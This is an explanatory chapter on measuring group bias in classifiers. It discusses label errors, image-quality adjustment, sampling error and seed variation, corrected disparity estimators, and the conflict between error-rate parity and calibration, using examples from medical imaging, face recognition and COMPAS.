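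Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defended their study in a joint reply to this letter and to another, which argued that assessments of bias must account for confounders. Part of their case holds whatever the cause of the difference. A hospital that adopted such a network would inherit any faults in the data behind it, and an unexplained 10-point difference in missed disease is a good reason to investigate before using it. But a causal claim needs more evidence than a warning does. The claim that a network "systematically underdiagnoses" is about patients' actual diseases, so it requires labels that can be trusted in every group. Yang and colleagues later balanced the test set by age, race and prevalence, but this answers only part of the objection because balancing does not correct the labels.

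Late diagnosis can distort the comparison in the other direction. Ferrante and Echeveste note in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) that people with poor access to care often reach a hospital when their disease is more advanced and therefore easier to see. Case mix can hide a gap here too, since a classifier could be worse for these patients at each stage of the disease and still look better for them overall. This is impossible to detect if the labels record only whether a patient is ill, so Ferrante and Echeveste recommend more detailed labels.

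### How label errors create or hide a gap

Label errors can create a gap or hide one, depending on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes. Label errors that are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes lower its measured accuracy, as irreducible noise does. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate for both groups, and 2% of A's labels and 12% of B's are wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% for A and 84.2% for B, a 9-point gap that comes entirely from the label errors.

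The errors in B's labels may follow a pattern that the classifier can learn. For example, doctors might record one in five of the women who have a disease as healthy because those women have unusual symptoms. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly will score 100% for both women and men, but it will miss a fifth of the ill women. More data of the same kind would only help it copy the mistake more precisely. The earlier case of a university that held some students back is similar, except that the university's records were accurate and its treatment of those students was unfair.

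For some tasks, labels can only be checked against human judgement. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) lists cultural differences in how annotators interpret expressions as one source of bias in emotion recognition datasets. If annotators often mistake neutral expressions for anger in one group, a classifier that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

An auditor can test for both problems by having experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the original labels, preferably using better evidence, such as a CT scan instead of an X-ray. The sample has to include cases where the classifier and the label agree, because checking only the disagreements would find label errors that create a gap but miss those that hide one.

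### Anatomy and the male–female gap

A gap sometimes seems to come from anatomy. The shadow of breast tissue on a chest X-ray can obscure the lower lungs, and even radiologists find those areas harder to examine in women. Ferrante and Echeveste describe a result that appears to confirm this. Networks trained only on images of women still detected some conditions, including collapsed lung, less well in women than in men, so a lack of women in the training data cannot explain the difference.

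In *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias…?*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested the anatomical explanation on two public collections, from the US National Institutes of Health and from Stanford. They varied the proportion of women in the training data, and changed the sampling to limit the influence of label errors and of patients with far more images than others. The gaps remained when they then cropped the images to remove the breasts.

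The cropping experiment is only suggestive, because cropping also removes part of the lungs. The comparison of the two collections is better evidence. The networks' performance for women relative to men differed strongly between the collections, even for the same disease. Women's anatomy does not change much from one hospital to another, so a purely anatomical cause should produce similar gaps in both. Weng and colleagues concluded that factors specific to each dataset were the main cause. Ferrante and Echeveste suggest candidates, including label errors, recording quality and confounders distributed differently between men and women.

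Anatomy may still matter for some diseases, but a plausible physical explanation for a gap is easy to think of and can discourage people from looking for a fault they could fix.

### Should an audit adjust for image quality?

Suppose that a face recognition system is right about 98% of well-exposed photographs and 80% of underexposed ones, whatever the person's skin colour. The camera underexposes 5% of people with light skin and 30% of people with dark skin. The accuracies are

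$$\text{light: } 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 97.1\%, \qquad \text{dark: } 0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.80 = 92.6\%.$$

Controlling for exposure with any of the methods for adjusting case mix would reduce this 4.5-point gap to zero, but it is much less clear whether the analyst should control for it.

The argument for adjusting for exposure is that the classifier does equally well for both groups when the photographs are equally good. Better lighting would remove the gap, but replacing the classifier with another of the same kind would not. On this view, exposure is a confounder, and attributing the gap to the classifier would lead developers to fix the wrong component. Adjusting also allows a fair comparison of two products that different customers have tested with different cameras.

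The argument against adjusting for exposure is that poor exposure is one of the ways dark skin leads to worse service. A true confounder would be a separate difference between the groups, for example if one group lived near an airport with an old camera. Here the same camera photographs everyone, and somebody chose settings that suit light skin. Adjusting for exposure removes the effect that the person being photographed experiences. The developers may share the responsibility, because if they knew that cameras often underexpose dark skin, they could have trained the classifier on more underexposed photographs and raised the figure of 80%.

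Both arguments are sound, because the first is about the classifier alone and the second is about the system that includes the camera. An audit for group bias in the classifier alone should adjust for exposure, unless better training could have reduced its effect. An airport that wants to know whether its gates treat travellers equally should not adjust, because it chose the camera as well as the classifier. If the audit reports both figures, 4.5 points before adjustment and zero after it, the airport can see that it has a problem and that the problem is in the photography.

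Adjusting for quality is harder than this example suggests, because measures of quality can depend on skin tone or on the classifier. Kabbani and colleagues examined the measures in an international standard for face images, using skin-tone labels for about 900 people. Most measures, including the overall quality score, showed no clear difference between skin tones, but average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light) gave darker skin lower scores. A well-exposed photograph of a dark face is darker than one of a light face, so an analyst who adjusts for brightness is partly adjusting for skin tone. The analyst could then wrongly attribute a gap to photo quality.

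Quality scores designed for face recognition estimate how useful an image will be to a recognition algorithm. They carry a different risk, because many of them are derived from such an algorithm. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (Babnik and Štruc, 2022) tested eight quality measures with three recognition networks on 20,000 photographs, balanced by race and sex. Babnik and Štruc discarded the photographs with the lowest scores and measured how far the rate of missed matches fell in each group. With nearly all the face-specific measures, it fell most for white people. General measures of image quality were less biased but also less useful. Babnik and Štruc attribute much of the bias to the recognition networks. If a network represents Black faces poorly, a score derived from it may be low even for good photographs of Black people. Adjusting for that score would then attribute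 the network's errors to the quality of the photographs. Measurements that do not use the face, such as the light level in the room or the camera's settings, avoid both problems.

Adjustment is least controversial when the performance measure depends on image quality. Ferrante and Echeveste give the example of programs that outline organs. The Dice coefficient, a common measure of their accuracy, is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. If a program misses one row of pixels of a square organ, it scores 0.984 when the organ is 32 pixels wide and 0.968 when it is 16 pixels wide. Hospitals with less money tend to have lower-resolution images, so their patients would seem to get worse outlines. Ferrante and Echeveste suggest reducing the sharper images to the same resolution before computing the score.

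### The whole system in use

Many face recognition systems first check the quality of a photograph and reject it if the score is too low. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (Dörsch, Schlett and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to measure whether such checks reject one group more often. One measure calculates the share of each group's images that would score below a threshold, subtracts the lowest share from the highest, and averages this difference over all the relevant thresholds.

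Accuracy figures can leave out the rejected images. If a check rejects 20 of every 1,000 photographs from group A and 200 from group B, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of the rest, its error rate is 5% for both groups, even though 69 people in A and 240 in B did not get a correct result. The National Physical Laboratory avoided one form of this problem by counting a photograph that the algorithm could not process as a search that found nobody. However, its photographers retook bad pictures, so its test could not show whether some groups needed more attempts.

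What happens to the people in the database also depends on whom the police search for. With the threshold at 0.7, the laboratory estimated who would appear as the top candidate in searches for people not in the database.

| People the police search for | Searches that return anyone | Black women among top candidates | White men among top candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 34% | 37% | 4% |
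| In proportion to arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the totals, but the second row still contains a large disparity. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in these figures and 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. (The test database held equal numbers from each group, so the shares would be different in the real one.)

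People then review the candidates, a step the laboratory left out of its evaluation. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results emphasises that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both assess every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. If reviewers caught every false match, the gap in false matches would take up officers' time but would not lead to wrongful arrests. The inspectors' findings of November 2026 suggest that reviewers do not always do this. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied on one too heavily. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026.

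People also choose the settings at which a system runs. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An audit of the algorithm would measure the false match rate at each threshold, but the size of the gap in practice depended on the threshold the police preferred.

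## Sampling error and run-to-run variation

Even when two groups have equally hard cases and equally good labels, the measured gap between them depends on who happens to be in the test set and on random variation in training. Because of this chance variation, most measures of disparity are too high on average, especially when groups are small or there are many of them.

### Why measured gaps are too large

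Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of the people in every group, and the test set has 100 people from each. The standard error of a group's measured accuracy, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 3 \text{ points}.$$

Even if a classifier is equally accurate on every group, one group might score 92% and another 87% by chance. The difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative, so its average is above zero even when the true accuracies are equal. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected difference is the standard error of a single group's score times a constant that grows with the number of groups, from 1.13 for two groups to 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten.

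| Number of groups | Expected gap, 100 people in each | Expected gap, 1,000 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 2.9 points |

There is no true gap in this table. With ten groups, an auditor who picked the best and worst groups and tested only that pair at the usual 5% level would still find a statistically significant gap more than half the time.

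The exaggeration is much smaller when the true gap is large. If two groups have true accuracies of 95% and 88%, as at the first hospital in the opening example, and each group has 100 test patients, the measured absolute gap will average about 7.1 points instead of 7.

Lum, Zhang and Bower's *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the problem affects all the common ways of summarising disparities across groups, including the highest figure minus the lowest (the form of the AUC gap), the ratio of the two, and the average distance from the mean. Part of the proof uses the fact that the average absolute value of a quantity is at least as large as the absolute value of its average. If chance puts group A three points ahead half the time and three points behind the other half, the average difference is zero but the average absolute difference is three points.

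This can also mislead someone who compares attributes. Lum and colleagues imagine a company that divides its users into 15 age groups and 40 language groups. If people are spread evenly across the groups, the model will tend to look more unequal by language even when the true disparities are the same. Leaving out the small groups would avoid the problem but exclude people who may already be marginalised.

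### The double-corrected estimator

Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the groups' results as a measure of disparity because its upward bias has a simple formula. Let $Y_k$ be the measured accuracy of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true accuracy, $\sigma_k$ its standard error and $K$ the number of groups. Then

$$E[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

For the ten equal groups above, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0009, the square of 3 percentage points. To correct for this, one can estimate each group's sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$ as $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the group's size, and subtract the average of these estimates from the measured variance. This correction dates from 1954.

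The ordinary correction gives a good single estimate, but an auditor also needs an interval. The usual way to get one is the bootstrap, which resamples the test data repeatedly and recomputes the estimate each time. Resampling adds to the chance variation already in the test data, so the ordinary correction subtracts too little. The double-corrected estimator allows for both sources of variation.

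1. From the $n_k$ test cases of each group, draw $n_k$ cases at random with replacement and compute their accuracy, $Y_k^*$.
2. Compute the variance of the $Y_k^*$ across the groups.
3. For each group, estimate the variance that comes from the original sampling and the resampling together:

$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right) \times \frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}.$$

4. Subtract the average of these estimates from the variance in step 2, and replace a negative result with zero.
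5. Repeat the steps many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

For a group of 100 with 90% accuracy, step 3 gives 0.00179, almost twice the 0.0009 of the ordinary correction.

Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated data with about 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either all had 50 members or ranged in size from 10 to 90. True accuracy was either 80% for every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

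| Scenario | No correction | Ordinary correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the other two intervals indicated a disparity every single time.

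They then trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, which would suggest clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

The correction is least reliable for very small groups. If a group has one member, its measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so $Y(1-Y)$ is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though one case provides almost no evidence about the group. The simulations had no group smaller than 10, but in the Adult data many combinations of race and age contain a single person.

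### Training the same model again

A larger test set reduces the uncertainty about one particular model. It does not show whether the same training method would produce the same gap again. Someone who wants to know how a deployed classifier treats people needs only the former, since its gap affects them even if another training run would have removed it. A claim that one method is fairer than another requires evidence from several runs. (Variance between possible models is also a cause of real error, as the decomposition into noise, poor fit and variance showed.)

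Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that this variation confounds much research on fair classification. They split the COMPAS data on reoffending into training and test sets in ten ways, and trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of each training set. One forest had an error rate of 40.5% for non-white defendants and 31.5% for white defendants. Another had error rates of 35.2% and 42.2%. Their overall error rates were almost identical, at 37.4% and 37.6%, but a researcher who trained only the first could have reported a gap of 9 points against non-white defendants, and one who trained only the second a gap of 7 points against white defendants. These two forests are the extremes of about a thousand and were evaluated on different test sets, so the contrast reflects chance in the test sample as well as in training. On average, the forests'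 error rates for the two groups were close to equal.

Cooper and colleagues also measured how often two models trained on different samples agree about the same person. For about a quarter of the COMPAS test cases, the models agreed only about half the time, so the prediction each of those defendants received was close to random. Group averages can be equal even when many individual decisions are arbitrary in this way.

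They conclude that most standard benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for this arbitrariness. Their results support a weaker claim. For mortgage applications in New York in 2017, the forests misclassified an average of 20.7% of non-white applicants and 17.4% of white ones, and these averages barely changed from one split of the data to the next. In their tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group rather than of its actual negatives and positives. Rates calculated this way can hide a gap between groups when base rates differ. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the reported false positive rates were 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones. If half of the non-white defendants and 60% of the white ones did not reoffend, the usual false positive rates would be 29% and 21%.

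Much of the run-to-run variation in neural networks' group gaps comes from the order of the training examples. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks 50 times in each setting on census data and on CelebA. After each epoch, or pass through the data, they measured the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between women and men. On the income task, the gaps rose and fell together in runs with the same data order but different starting parameters, with a correlation of 0.94. When runs had the same starting parameters but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. Overall performance varied much less than the gaps. Predictions changed most often during training for high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income.

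They also found a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. Once accuracy had settled, the gaps at successive epochs of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. This also creates a risk of selective reporting, because a developer can search one run for an epoch with a small gap and publish that version.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds. The usual 95% interval from resampling the test recordings was 1.76 points wide. Six results span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, whereas a 95% interval spans almost four, so the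 standard deviation between seeds was roughly four times the sampling error.

When Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of test recordings used to compare accents from 2,333 to 8,998, the sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on most measures. The usual test on recordings similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because error rates on those recordings differed by only 0.04 points across the six seeds.

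Some systems vary very little between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines an adjustment to the predictions of an early warning system, and the group measures for gender and residency were the same for all 20 seeds. The group sizes determined which group the adjustment favoured, and they do not depend on the seed.

Even a finished model can give different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer did the calculations. Changes confined to the arithmetic altered a few individual decisions but no verdict in their planned, unweighted tests. But a lower-precision configuration of one language model reduced the gap between women and men in positive answers from 5.67 to 4.17 points, enough to pass an audit with a limit of 5 points. Every pass-or-fail verdict that changed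 at the original thresholds had a sampling interval that contained the limit, so sampling error already made it uncertain.

### Bias as a sample size

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn sampling error into a measure of bias. They ask how many people a test would need in order to detect the difference between two error rates, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The fewer it needs, the more biased the classifier. The number in each group is approximately

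$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2.$$

The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ set the test's false-alarm rate and the rate at which it misses a real difference. The paper's tables match $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 1.282$, which give a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Other values multiply every $N$ by the same factor, so they do not change which classifier counts as more biased.

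For error rates of 1% and 2%, the two arcsines are 0.1002 and 0.1419, and $N$ is about 2,460. For 10% and 11%, they are 0.3218 and 0.3381, and $N$ is about 16,090.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2,460 |
| 10% and 11% | 1 point | 1.1 | 16,090 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 213 |

The top two rows are equally biased when measured by the difference in error rates, and the first and last rows are equally biased when measured by the ratio. The sample size needed to detect the gap is different for all three rows. Using sample size also avoids a problem that ratios have with very accurate classifiers. Error rates of one and two per million have a ratio of 2, but detecting that gap would take about 25 million people in each group.

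The choice of bias measure can reverse a ranking. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared five face recognition algorithms on white women and men. One recognised 95.78% of the women and 98.78% of the men. It was the least biased by difference, the most biased by ratio and the second least biased by sample size.

The measure is useful for planning an audit but less convincing as a definition of bias. In each of the top two rows, the worse-served group gets one more wrong answer per hundred people. Whether that is worse when it doubles the error rate is a moral question, and how easy the difference is to detect doesn't settle it. The formula also treats the error rates as exact. If the 1% and 2% came from one error and two errors in groups of 100, one more correct answer in the worse-served group would make the rates equal and $N$ infinite.

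### A working procedure

An audit should start with an interval for the gap itself. Suppose the hospital measures accuracies of 95% and 88% on 200 patients from each group. The separate 95% intervals, 92.0% to 98.0% and 83.5% to 92.5%, overlap, and a reader might conclude that there is no clear difference. But the interval for the gap is

$$7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200}} \times 100 = 7 \pm 5.4 \text{ points},$$

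or 1.6 to 12.4, which excludes zero. With 100 patients in each group it would run from −0.7 to 14.7. If some patients have several images, the analyst should resample patients rather than images, as *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (2026) does, because images of the same person are not independent evidence.

The simple formula is unreliable for small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare the rate of positive answers in each group with the rate among everyone else. They use such a formula when there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative answers on each side. Otherwise they start from a deliberately vague prior distribution over the rates, update it with the data and read the interval from the result. They compared this method on COMPAS with the common practice of flagging any gap above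 10 points. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of 20 divisions of the data, while their test gave the same answer each time. In the Adult data, the fixed limit also missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group.

To compare two models, the analyst should test both on the same people and score both on each resample of those people. Much of the sampling error then cancels in the difference. If two models are each right about 90% of 1,000 people, and exactly one of them is right in 4% of cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.6 points. Treating the results as coming from separate test sets would give 1.3 points. The same resampling works for the difference between two models' group gaps.

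Claims about a training method also need repeated runs, with the spread between runs reported separately from the sampling interval. One measure of ethnic disparity used by Ginjala and colleagues is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. They estimate that two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on this measure before the difference exceeds what the seed could produce. A handful of runs would be enough for some measures, but they calculate that accents would need 94, which they call "more than anyone will train". These numbers are rough because they come from only six seeds.

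Finally, the analysis should account for the number of comparisons. With 14 independent comparisons and no true differences, there is a 51% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. *TWICE* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of intensive-care patients, did better than the strongest competing model in one of 14 patient groups by this standard, and the paper notes that chance would produce about one such result. This caution is sensible but perhaps too strong here, because the published interval, 0.004 to 0.020 in AUC, implies a p-value of about 0.003, which is near the threshold under a strict correction.

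That correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies it after comparing each subgroup with all other patients. With ten groups, this takes ten tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. Correcting for ten comparisons would widen the interval for the hospital's 7-point gap to −0.8 to 14.8, which includes zero again. An auditor who has good reason to suspect a particular gap should therefore name it before looking at the data and test it on its own.

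### When a group is too small

All these precautions protect against false alarms, but they also make it easier to overlook a real disadvantage. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B, and the test set has 1,000 people from A but only 30 from B. The standard error of the gap is 7.4 points, so a test at the 5% level will miss the 10-point gap about 73% of the time.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier gives a negative answer to 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative answers, before their test can detect a disadvantage. The consistent result for the small COMPAS group is therefore less reassuring, because a test with little power will also consistently detect no disadvantage.

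Summary scores can account for sampling error. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the distance from zero to the nearest point in a gap's interval. The hospital's 7-point gap would count as 1.6 points with 200 patients per group and as zero with 100. This keeps noise out of the total, but a zero can mean either that the groups are nearly equal or that the sample was too small to tell.

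A report can distinguish the two by stating which groups were too small to test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) does so for 158 patient groups in a comparison of two models. For heart patients aged 80 or over, the estimated difference between the models was 0.307, above the study's limit of 0.25, but the group was too small to meet the full rule for high priority. The paper explains that "no subgroup was high priority" means that no group met this rule, not that every estimate was low.

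Showing that a classifier performs nearly equally well on two groups requires a different test. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, and the whole interval must lie within that margin. Selvaraj and colleagues used a 5-point margin when they called their result for race inconclusive. With 90% accuracy in both groups, meeting that margin requires at least 277 people from each, even if the measured gap is zero. With 1,000 people from A and 30 from B, a measured gap of 10 points has an interval from about −4 to 24, and the auditor should report that range instead of "no significant difference".

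## Per-group error rates, calibration and worst-group performance

Even a precisely measured accuracy gap counts all mistakes equally. A binary classifier can miss a positive case or raise a false alarm about a negative one, and these errors rarely do equal harm. If the classifier mostly misses cases in one group and mostly raises false alarms in another, the groups can have the same accuracy but be treated very differently.

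### What equal accuracy can hide

Suppose a hospital tests a disease classifier on two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people the classifier misses | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Healthy people it flags | 2 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 36% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 73% |

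The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people whom the classifier misses, or one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, is the share of flagged people who really are ill. (The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides false alarms by the number of people flagged and calls the result the false positive rate, but that is one minus the PPV.)

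The accuracy gap is zero, but the classifier is nine times as likely to miss an ill person in group A as one in group B. If a miss means late treatment and a false alarm means a second test, group A is much worse off.

Real accuracy gaps can mislead in the same way. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a network for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was 83% accurate for Black patients and 87% for white patients. It missed 40% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 57% among white patients, but raised more false alarms about Black patients (11% against 6%). Someone worried mainly about missed disease would wrongly conclude from the accuracy figures that the network worked better for white patients.

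### Equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose that both error rates should be the same in every group. They call this equalised odds. With $\hat Y$ for the classifier's answer and $Y$ for the true label, it requires

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid B, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only people whose true label is the favourable one, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

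Equalised odds has the advantage that a perfect classifier always satisfies it, whereas demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives developers a reason to collect better data about every group, because good results for the majority no longer make up for poor results elsewhere. But a classifier that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies equalised odds, so the size of the error rates still matters.

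A developer can impose equalised odds on a finished classifier by changing some of its answers at random. In the example above, the best way is to change 24% of the negative answers in group A to positive and 24% of the positive answers in group B to negative. All four error rates then become 27%, and accuracy falls from 80% to 73% in both groups. A developer with access to the underlying scores can instead choose a separate threshold for each group, which often reduces accuracy less.

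Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the predictions, the labels and the groups. They prove that two situations with different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can produce exactly the same figures, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

### Calibration within groups

Error rates depend on the threshold that turns a score into an answer. Calibration applies to the scores directly. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defines calibration within groups as the requirement that, among people with a given score, the expected share of positives equals that score in every group:

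$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s, g) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g.$$

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration does not depend on any later decision, which makes it useful when a score informs a human decision and there is no fixed threshold to analyse.

Some authors use a weaker definition of calibration, in which a given score must correspond to the same true risk in every group but need not equal that risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a score equal to one minus the true risk meets this definition, although it ranks people in reverse order of risk.

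Checking calibration can reveal a real disadvantage. The COMPAS data used in earlier examples come from Broward County, Florida, where the commercial tool COMPAS scored defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. The tool ignored sex, so it overstated the risk for women, and a judge who relied on it would have detained some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this.

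### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures is also about COMPAS. In 2016 the news site ProPublica called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated within each racial group.

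Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were compatible and connected. Suppose a share $p$ of $n$ people are positive.

1. There are $np$ positives, and the classifier catches $np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them.
2. For each positive it catches, it raises $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms. With a PPV of 80%, that is one false alarm for every four correct ones.
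3. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the number of negatives, $n(1-p)$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

A group's false positive rate (FPR) equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must therefore differ. Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and the classifier has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in group B. Group B's FPR is then 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. With the same PPV and FNR, group A's FPR would be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Group A can match any two of group B's PPV, FNR and FPR, but not all three.

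| | FNR | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Group A, same FNR and PPV | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Group A, same PPV and FPR | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Group A, same FNR and FPR | 20% | 94% | 5% |

To achieve the match in the third row, the classifier would have to miss four-fifths of the positives in group A. The base rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same PPV and FPR as white ones would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let the PPV differ.

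Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Let $m_1$ be the average score of a group's positives and $m_0$ that of its negatives. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

$$p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0 = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{m_0}{1-m_1}.$$

If both groups have the same $m_0$ and $m_1$, they must have the same base rate. The only exception is a perfect predictor, which scores every positive 1 and every negative 0.

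These results do not settle which measure matters. Chouldechova gives one reason to care about false positives. If a high-risk classification adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, then among people who would not have reoffended, the first group serves 1.8 months more on average. Differences in criminal history did not explain the whole gap in false positives in COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and charge severity.

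Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and points out that talk of a "tradeoff" assumes that both measures capture something important. All these measures also depend on labels. The COMPAS labels record whether police caught someone again, and according to figures Chouldechova cites, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than from another, the base rates and every measure calculated from them may be wrong.

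### One threshold, unequal error rates

The example of easy and hard cases showed that the best possible classifier can have different error rates for two groups when risk is distributed differently within them, even if their base rates are equal.

Hedden illustrates this with coins. Everyone gets a random coin, labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land in exactly the expected proportions, the results are as follows.

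| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

No algorithm could predict the coins better, and this one doesn't use the rooms to make its predictions. The 20-point accuracy gap comes entirely from irreducible noise, because the coins in room B are closer to 50/50. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness and finds that this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since a perfectly fair algorithm can violate them all.

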